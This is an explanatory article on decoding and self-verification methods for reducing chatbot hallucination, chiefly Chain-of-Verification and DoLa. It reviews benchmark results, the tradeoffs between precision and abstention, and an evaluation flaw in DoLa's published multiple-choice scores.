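# Self-Verification and Decoding Methods for Reducing Chatbot Hallucination

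## What these methods change and how their effect is measured

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement, such as a wrong birthplace or a court case that never took place. Developers can reduce hallucination by retraining the model or connecting it to a search engine. A third family of methods, which includes Chain-of-Verification, DoLa and self-consistency, changes only how the model arrives at an answer and leaves its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), argues that they are practical because they avoid the cost of another training run and most of them carry over from one model to another.

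### From text to the next token

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user's question and whatever the model has written so far enter the model as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one per token. These pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises the vectors by mixing in information from elsewhere in the text. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

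Suppose the text so far is "The war ended in" and only three years have any real chance of coming next, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Decoding is the procedure that then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so here it would pick a year other than the most probable one about a third of the time. Most systems that sample also have a setting called the temperature, and they divide the logits by it before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading year's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

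Two features of this procedure matter for hallucination. First, the model never revises a token it has written, and it predicts every later token from text that includes it. Even greedy decoding can therefore miss a highly probable word that follows a less probable one, as Wang and colleagues point out. Second, the probabilities are about text, because a base model has learned only to predict what comes next in documents. Instruction and preference training make it into a chatbot (a post-trained model) but keep the token-by-token procedure, which has no step that checks whether a sentence is true.

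### Where a method can intervene

Methods that don't retrain the model can intervene at three points. Chain-of-Verification has the model draft an answer, answer questions about the claims in its draft, and then rewrite it. DoLa intervenes earlier, as each token is generated, by contrasting the predictions of different layers to adjust the token probabilities. Self-consistency collects several answers to the same question and looks for what they have in common, without revising any of them.

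These methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and rest on the premise that a model can state a falsehood even when asking in another way would bring out the correct fact. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) give direct evidence for this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They found that models typically answered short, separate questions more accurately than they had stated the same facts in a long answer. In their illustration, the model begins a list of politicians born in New York City with Hillary Clinton, but answers Chicago when asked directly where Clinton was born.

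Such lapses are unsurprising given how models generate text. In a list of politicians born in New York, a famous New York politician is a likely next item, even if that person was born elsewhere. A false item also affects the text that follows, and Dhuliawala and colleagues observe that models tend to repeat their own earlier hallucinations when these are in their context. Sampling adds more errors. In the invented example above, even if the most probable year is correct, a third of the runs will give a wrong date.

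The same premise limits all three methods. They add no knowledge when used closed-book (without search or documents). If the model's parameters do not contain a birth date, asking repeatedly will not supply it. If training has instilled a falsehood firmly enough, the model will give it in the draft, the check and every repeated answer.

How much lies beyond that limit depends on the questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time, without tools, on 1,000 short questions about mostly obscure facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly. With tools enabled, performance was nearly perfect. This gap is wider than it would be in everyday use because Haas and colleagues chose hard questions, partly by discarding those that every leading model could already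 answer. Missing knowledge doesn't account for the whole gap, since some of the lost answers are presumably stored in the models' parameters but not retrieved. A closed-book method could recover only these answers, and the benchmark cannot distinguish them from answers the models lack.

### Precision, true content and abstention

Methods that cannot add knowledge are hard to judge mainly because they can still make an answer look much better. The usual measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's factual claims that are true. Suppose a chatbot writes a biography with 20 claims, 14 true and 6 false, for a precision of 70%. A checking procedure then marks 8 claims as doubtful and deletes them, and 5 of those are false. The shortened biography has 12 claims, 11 of them true, so precision rises to 92%, but the reader has lost three true facts and gained none. A stricter procedure could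 keep only the claim about which the model is most consistent, and would very likely reach 100%.

If the procedure had replaced the five false claims with correct ones, both precision and the number of true claims would have risen. Precision alone hardly distinguishes the two outcomes, so any report of precision also needs to include the number of true claims that remain.

Abstention, or declining to answer, is the same trade applied to a whole question. It removes errors, and it can also withhold answers that would have been correct. The results of Haas and colleagues show how far apart two models can stand on this. Converted from percentages into counts out of 1,000 questions, three of them look like this:

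| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Precision on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 436 | 11 | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 398 | 595 | 7 | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 54.1% |

Claude Opus 4 nearly matches the leader on precision by not answering almost two thirds of the questions, and it gives fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-4.1. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. Haas and colleagues use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones, and GPT-4.1 leads on it by 39.9 to 28.3. If one instead subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, Claude Opus 4 comes out slightly above zero and GPT-4.1 almost 200 questions below it. Neither rule is right in general, because a wrong drug dose is worse than a missing one, but a wrong guess in a pub quiz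 does no harm.

### FActScore and TruthfulQA

The standard measure of precision for long answers is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into small facts, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one statement about her birthplace and another about her prizes, so a sentence can be scored as partly correct. Testers usually ask the model for short biographies of many people. Dhuliawala and colleagues used an automated version, in which a second language model looks up passages and checks the facts. They cite Min's finding that the automated verdicts correlate well with those of human judges.

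Because FActScore is a share, a biography can score higher while containing fewer true facts, as with the shortened biography above. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also report the average number of facts. InstructGPT, an early instruction-trained model from OpenAI, scored 41.1% with 26.3 facts per biography, or roughly eleven true facts. A method that raised the score to 60% but cut the count to 15 would leave nine. FActScore also relies on Wikipedia, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model, though this is less of a problem for famous people.

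TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. It tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that are frequent in human writing, whereas a request for an obscure person's biography tests whether the model makes up missing details. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who built the test, count a free-form answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would therefore get a perfect truth score but be useless. For this reason they also rate whether each answer is informative, and the useful figure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

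The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA avoids the problem by removing the option, since the model does not write an answer. Instead, the tester checks whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the true answers on a list than to the false ones. This is convenient for research on decoding, but a better score does not necessarily mean that the model will write better answers of its own. The benchmark is also old, and Haas and colleagues describe it as saturated, meaning that recent models do so well on it that their scores reveal little about how they differ.

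### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Each model gets 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

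From these counts the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate. The definition, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* retains for the current version, is:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

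Leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) added GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

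A strong model with a rate of 59% answers far fewer than 59% of all questions wrongly, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42% and amounts to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Together these figures imply that it answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. It therefore gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also three to four times as many wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate of the models named here, but is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

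Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score also has a loophole, because a model can rank well by declining to answer. In November 2025, a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero, the highest at 4.8. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 54 on a revised version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy for models.

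Much of this movement comes from changes to the models themselves. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later it was higher again in GPT-6.2 Astra. A decoding or checking method therefore has no fixed baseline to improve on, because the number of errors it could remove and the number of answers the model already withholds can change considerably from one release to the next.

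## Chain-of-Verification: the model questions its own draft

Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) uses a model's greater accuracy on short, separate questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, developed it in 2023. The same model performs every step, and only the prompt changes.

### The four steps

In the example of politicians born in New York City, the model first drafts its list as usual, starting with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then reads the request and the draft and writes questions that could expose mistakes, such as where Bloomberg was born. Third, it answers these questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. Finally, it uses the draft, questions and answers to write a revised list, which keeps Trump, drops Clinton and Bloomberg, and names Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez next.

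The model writes the verification questions itself. If a draft dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, one question might be when the war started and ended. The prompts demonstrate each step with a few worked examples (three for biographies). The last prompt presents the verification answers as coming "from another source", although the same model wrote them, and the model has to produce a text that agrees with both the draft and the answers.

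### Why the draft stays hidden

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ mainly in what the model has in its context while it answers its own questions. In the joint variant, the model writes both the questions and the answers in response to a single prompt, with the draft still in context. This makes it more likely to repeat its errors. For example, once the draft has listed Clinton, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where Clinton was born.

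The two-step variant puts the questions into a new prompt without the draft, so the model can't copy from it. The factored variant gives every question its own prompt, which also stops one wrong answer from influencing the next. Factor+revise adds a comparison prompt for each claim, which shows the model the original statement and the verification answer. The model labels the statement consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent before it writes the final text. With one question per fact, a biography of 16 facts takes 16 answering prompts and 16 comparison prompts on top of drafting, planning and rewriting, though many of these prompts can run in parallel.

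The comparison can also go wrong when both statements are true. Dhuliawala and colleagues give an example in which the draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model answers 1836 when asked when Texas seceded from Mexico. They write that the comparison should detect an inconsistency. But these are different events and both dates are correct, so a model that followed the example would throw out a true statement.

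The form of the verification question matters too. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open questions with yes/no questions on lists taken from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. With the factored variant, precision was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes/no questions. The difference is small for a test of 55 questions, but their examples from ChatGPT suggest a reason. ChatGPT correctly gave July 29, 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but it agreed when asked whether the date was July 27. A yes/no question repeats the draft's claim to the model, which undoes part of the benefit of hiding the draft. In the joint variant, where the model sees the draft anyway, both kinds of question had a precision of 0.15.

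### What it gained and lost on Llama 65B

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from Llama 65B, a base model Meta released in early 2023, with greedy decoding and a few worked examples in each prompt. The two-step variant raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36 on 56 list questions built from the Wikidata database, such as one about politicians born in Boston.

MultiSpanQA contains questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. On 418 of these, the factored variant raised the F1 score from 0.39 to 0.48. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, rose from 0.38 to 0.46, so here the method added correct answers that were missing from the draft.

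Biographies show a different pattern. The last two columns of the table below come from multiplying the average number of facts by the average FActScore. They are approximate because FActScore is an average over texts of different lengths.

| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B alone | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| CoVe, joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
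| CoVe, factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| CoVe, factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the false facts and only about half a true fact per biography, which is a good tradeoff. The explicit comparison made the tradeoff good, since the factored variant without it lost almost two true facts per biography and left more false ones.

Llama 65B scored 71.4, higher than ChatGPT (58.7) and the search-based PerplexityAI (61.6). But the score measures only precision, and Llama's biographies contained fewer true facts. ChatGPT's contained 34.7 facts on average, of which about 20 were true, more than twice as many as in Llama's. PerplexityAI's contained about 25 true facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that the worked examples in the prompt largely determine how long Llama's texts are.

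Verification had a larger drawback on the Wikidata lists. It cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction, though it is more than a third of the correct names, a drop from about 33 to 21 over all 56 questions. After verification, the average answer contained roughly one name, while Wikidata typically has some 600 correct answers to each question. The factored variant kept more of the correct entries on the harder Wikipedia categories, where they fell only from 0.55 to 0.52 per answer while precision rose from 0.12 to 0.22.

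Errors in the verification answers probably explain much of the loss of correct names. Llama answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly, whereas only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were correct. But the other 30% of its answers were wrong, and a wrong birthplace can remove a person who belongs on the list. If these errors were equally common for right and wrong names, about three in ten correct names would disappear, which is close to the actual loss. A wrong name is less likely to be kept by mistake, because the model would have to give the one city that the user asked about.

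Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether the biographies scored higher simply because they were shorter. They cut the long biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, and its FActScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. Zhao, Hooi and Ng note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) that longer responses are often less precise, so length may matter somewhat more than this test suggests. They draw partly on *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which varied only the length requested from GPT-4o, between 100 and 500 words. Even so, length is unlikely to explain a 15-point gain from dropping four facts.

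### The dispute over self-correction

If a model can correct its answer, it is unclear why it didn't give the correct one at the start. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises this puzzle and reports that self-correction without outside feedback usually makes answers worse. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, apparently because the wrong options looked plausible enough that being asked to review its answer pushed the model towards them.

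Earlier studies had found large improvements on the same tests. Huang and colleagues attribute these to the fact that the studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. Without this help, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on the mathematics problems to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

The objection applies only partly to CoVe. Huang and colleagues did not test CoVe, and their procedure has the model look for problems in an answer it can see. This most resembles the joint variant, generally the weakest of the four. Their tests are also mostly about reasoning, except for a closed-book version of HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. GPT-4 scored 49% on it both before review and after one round, then 43% after two, but 100 questions provide only weak evidence.

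Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the conflicting results on self-correction and largely sided with the sceptics. They found no major work in which a model, under fair conditions, had improved its answers to general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback. They name CoVe as an exception because a list of politicians, for example, can be checked one entry at a time, and checking one person's birthplace is much easier than compiling the list. They add that many real tasks can't be split into easier checks like this.

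*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested the four steps of Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) on four models, without tools, for molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements). For formation energies, the error rate was 29.5% with CoVe and 31.3% without, which the study counts as no improvement. A formation energy is a single number, so the obvious verification question just repeats the original one.

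Another criticism from Kamoi and colleagues does apply to the 2023 results. They argue that a method that calls the model many times should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as collecting several answers and taking the most common one. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared CoVe only with methods that produce a single answer, so we can't tell from their results whether using the extra computation another way would have worked better.

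### Recognising facts and recalling them

More recent work supports the idea that checking a fact can be easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could judge a proposed one. The models consistently learned to judge cures before they could name them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to name the cure, but their ability to judge it declined more slowly.

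The same gap exists in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. The gap depends on how much has been written about a subject. The models did well at both tasks with recent stock-market prices and poorly at both with old lottery numbers. Checking should therefore help most with facts in between, which the model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall reliably.

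CoVe's mechanism differs somewhat from this. Davidson and colleagues studied yes/no judgements, while CoVe worked best with open questions, and "Where was Clinton born?" is itself a test of recall. The jump from 17% to 70% on Wikidata came from asking for the fact in a simpler setting. The results from Davidson and colleagues also give a reason to prefer open questions. When they trained models on a fact and later on a changed version of it, the models named only the new answer but still accepted the old one, so an open question would probably catch an outdated claim that a yes/no check would let through.

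### Does it still help newer models?

The most direct evidence is discouraging. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) tested factor+revise on four sets of requests for long answers, using Llama 3.1 70B, a post-trained model considerably stronger than Llama 65B. The factuality score fell slightly on three sets (from 64.3 to 63.8, 52.0 to 49.5, and 63.8 to 61.5). On biographies, where the method had done so well in 2023, it rose from 37.1 to 37.7. In head-to-head comparisons of helpfulness, the verified answers beat the unaided model's answers only 31% to 39% of the time.

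One rerun isn't conclusive, but it fits a wider pattern. Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, found that methods that substantially improve weaker models often fail to improve better ones. They did not test CoVe, which is not among the six methods listed in their research group's summary of the study (UVA SRG, *TMLR*). Their finding is therefore only a reason to doubt that CoVe's gains on a model from early 2023 carry over to better models.

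Many current models already reason at length before they answer, but longer reasoning may not help them catch their own errors. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 such models from 2025 on closed-book questions and varied how long they reasoned. For most of them, longer reasoning neither raised accuracy consistently nor reduced hallucination. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to over 15% more of the questions on one test as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

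Longer reasoning mostly changed how often the models answered. When it reduced Grok-3 mini's errors, 93% of the answers that were no longer wrong had become abstentions. When it increased the errors of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended with fairly high confidence in the wrong year.

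This looks a lot like the weakness of the joint variant, because the model's first guess stays in view while it reasons. Longer thinking is therefore a poor stand-in for the factored variant, and the results of Zhao and colleagues don't show that separate questions would fail too. They do, however, prove a limit that covers both. Let c be the question, A its correct answer, p the trained model, T the record of everything the model writes in response to any number of prompts, and R the final answer. Then

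I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that no amount of questioning can extract more information about the answer than training put into the model. If there are m equally likely answers, the probability of error is at least

1 − (I(A; p | c) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday the model has learned nothing about, with 365 possible dates, this gives an error rate of at least 88%. Pure guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. The proof does not rule out methods that draw out facts the model has learned but fails to state, which is presumably how CoVe made its gains on MultiSpanQA.

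A model can also be trained to follow this routine. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this with a similar sequence of draft, question and check, which cut hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% but lowered recall by 0.4–5.7%.

### Answering the questions from documents

The limit no longer applies once the model can look things up, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested retrieval as the obvious extension. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes such a system for engineers. The system fetches documents such as technical standards and design files, and the model uses them both to write the draft and to answer the verification questions. Each answer gets a confidence score. If the score is too low, the system fetches more documents and tries again, and it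 flags any claim it still can't verify.

Joseph reports a 28% gain in factual accuracy, with a FActScore of 71.4 against 55.9 for ordinary CoVe. These numbers should not count as evidence, because the 28% and all nine figures in the main results table also appear in the 2023 results of Dhuliawala and colleagues, who used no documents. In the 2023 results, 71.4 is the biography score for factor+revise, and 55.9 is the score for Llama 65B with no verification.

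The rerun on Llama 3.1 70B provides better evidence. When *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* added retrieved passages to the verification step, factuality scores were higher than the unaided model's on all four sets, but only one gain was sizeable (from 64.3 to 67.4), and the others were about one point or less. Helpfulness fell further, and the verified answers won only 23% to 32% of comparisons. The gains may also owe little to verification itself. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would let the model consult the documents for its first draft as well.

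Search made a larger difference in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which tested longer reasoning rather than CoVe. On questions that require hard-to-find documents, longer reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's correct answers from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and produced more wrong answers.

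*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search for evidence, describes how retrieval can fail. If the document collection lacks the relevant fact, the check can't correct the claim. A model that has to cite something may also attach an irrelevant document to a false statement, making it look better supported. Checking can begin only after the draft is complete, so the user waits about twice as long for an answer.

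## DoLa: contrasting the model's layers at each token

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token, so it doesn't need a finished draft. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) developed it at MIT and Microsoft. They started from evidence that a model's early layers mostly handle grammar and general plausibility, while much of its factual knowledge enters in the later ones. If that is right, a token whose probability rises sharply in the late layers is more likely to be correct than one that was probable all along.

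DoLa uses the capital of Washington State as an example. Seattle keeps a high probability through all the layers, presumably because a well-known city fits the sentence. Olympia, the correct answer, becomes probable only in the higher layers.

### How DoLa scores a token

Normally, only the last layer's output goes through the step that produces a logit for every token. But each layer makes only a limited change to the vectors it receives, so DoLa can also apply this step to an earlier layer's output to get next-token probabilities.

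For each new token, DoLa reads the probabilities of the last layer and of several candidate early layers. In the 32-layer Llama 7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half of the stack. Whoever sets up the system chooses the half that works better on a set of trial questions. DoLa then selects the candidate that differs most from the last layer. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

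JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/M(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has a maximum of log 2, when they share no token. Chuang and colleagues measured it as Llama 7B answered a question about who was the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, and when. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence from the last layer stayed high until the last few layers. For words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was already small by the middle layers. They concluded that the model's predictions for easy words are mostly settled by the middle layers, while its predictions for facts keep changing until the last few.

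Each token x then gets the score

log(q_last(x) / q_early(x))

where q_last and q_early are its probabilities in the last layer and the selected early layer. DoLa discards every token whose final probability is below 0.1 times that of the most probable token, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into new probabilities. Since the scores are logarithms of ratios, each new probability is simply the token's ratio divided by the sum of the ratios.

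With invented numbers for the Washington example, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Final probability | Early probability | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Tacoma | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | removed |

Greedy decoding would have chosen Seattle, but DoLa chooses Olympia. The cutoff here is 0.05, a tenth of Seattle's probability of 0.50. Without the cutoff, Tacoma would have won with 20/29, or 69%, because its probability grew twentyfold between layers, even though it was still tiny. However, the formula doesn't measure truth. If Olympia had been probable from the start and Seattle had risen late, the formula would have favoured Seattle.

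The cutoff also protects words that are easy to predict. A word that is nearly certain in both layers has a ratio close to 1, so without the cutoff, an unlikely word with a higher ratio could replace it. Once the top token's probability exceeds about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so DoLa always keeps the top token and can't correct it if it is wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found 10 to 35 times as many highly confident errors in chatbots as in the base models behind them. They tried DoLa and four other methods that need no retraining, and none removed more than about 8% of these errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

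DoLa also needs access to the model's early layers, which only someone who runs the model can read. For closed commercial models, only the company can use it. Chain-of-Verification can be used by anyone who can send prompts to a chatbot.

### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of Llama 1, the family of early-2023 base models also used in the first Chain-of-Verification experiments, so these figures too are mainly of historical interest. On the free-answer form of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers rated both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. A version of GPT-3 trained to rate such answers did the scoring. The table gives the percentages without and with DoLa.

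| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| Llama 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| Llama 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| Llama 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The two smaller models became more truthful. In the two larger ones, much of the gain came from answering questions they had previously declined, and Llama 33B gave more false answers with DoLa than without it. DoLa corrected Llama 33B's date for the official signing of the Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776 to August 2. But when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model went from answering "I have no comment" to claiming that they make it harder to hide.

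The multiple-choice results looked even better. For Llama 7B, the usual score, MC2, which is the share of probability that falls on the true answers in a list, rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. On FACTOR, which asks the model to pick the true continuation of a passage from four options, Chuang and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 4 points, although their individual results show gains of 0.2 to 3.7. DoLa added only 1% to 8% to the time per token, a small increase compared with the dozens of extra prompts that Chain-of-Verification can require.

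### A fault in the multiple-choice scores

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten base models from seven families. For each model they tried four ranges of early layers, then six cutoffs with the best range. They also found an error in how Chuang and colleagues calculated the original scores.

To score an answer from a list, a tester normally adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. A log probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's raw scores, the logarithms of the ratios, without first applying the softmax. Da Silva and colleagues found that these raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raised the total and gave longer answers an advantage unrelated to their content. On some TruthfulQA questions, the longest answer is true.

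Suppose a false answer has 3 tokens, a true one has 8, and the model gives every token a log probability of −1. The totals are −3 and −8, so the false answer scores higher. Adding 10 to each token's score changes the totals to 27 and 72, so the true answer now scores higher, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

Da Silva and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. They left out the early layers, added a constant to the plain model's raw token scores, and skipped the softmax. The table shows MC2 in percent for six of the ten models.

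| Model | Plain model | DoLa, corrected | DoLa, uncorrected | Plain model plus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

For Llama 7B, the corrected score is 52 instead of the published 64. That is still an improvement, but it depends on switching off the cutoff. With the original cutoff of 0.1, the score is 44. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gain nothing. Adding a constant instead of contrasting layers does about as well as uncorrected DoLa, or better, in all six models.

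The large MC2 loss on Qwen 2 72B depends heavily on the cutoff. Da Silva and colleagues chose each model's settings by a different score, MC1, which counts how often the top-ranked answer is true, and for this model they chose a cutoff of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.1, its MC2 was about 60, a loss of 3 points instead of 17. DoLa still didn't help the model, and even with the best settings its MC1 fell from 44% to 39%.

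On FACTOR, Llama 7B still improved after the correction (from 58% to 63%), while the other nine models changed by between −3 and +1 points. So DoLa helped the model family on which Chuang and colleagues developed it, but helped most others very little.

More recent results seem to contradict this, but they presumably contain the same length bias. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that DoLa raises MC2 from 49.1% to 57.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.0% to 56.3% on Mistral 7B, but it follows the original evaluation protocol and does not mention the fault. The paper also compares DoLa with three other rules for choosing the early layer. On Mistral 7B all four rules scored 56.3% or 56.4%, which suggests that the content of the early layer matters little.

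### Why the contrast often does nothing

Da Silva and colleagues traced the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. DoLa relies on the wrong answer being probable in early layers and the right one catching up later. In most of the models they examined, however, both answers had low probabilities until a certain layer and then rose together. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore gives both a similar boost. If Seattle and Olympia each had an early probability of 0.00001 in the example above, their ratios of final to early probability would be 50,000 and 40,000, and Seattle would stay ahead.

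Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured how little the early layers contain. They gave the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 trivia questions and calculated the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early layers that DoLa selected. The highest possible entropy for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. (The figures must be in natural units, because Yu and colleagues also report early-layer probabilities of around 0.00001 per token, close to 1/128,256. In bits the maximum would be about 17.) The full model was in effect choosing among about four tokens, and the early layer among nearly the whole vocabulary. On average, their lists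 of the 25 highest-ranked tokens had fewer than one token in common.

A uniform early layer cancels out of the formula. If every token has an early probability of 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, its score is

log(q_last(x) / (1/V)) = log q_last(x) + log V

The term log V is the same for every token, so the softmax removes it. This leaves the model's own final probabilities with the unlikely tokens cut off, so greedy decoding picks the same token it would have picked without the contrast.

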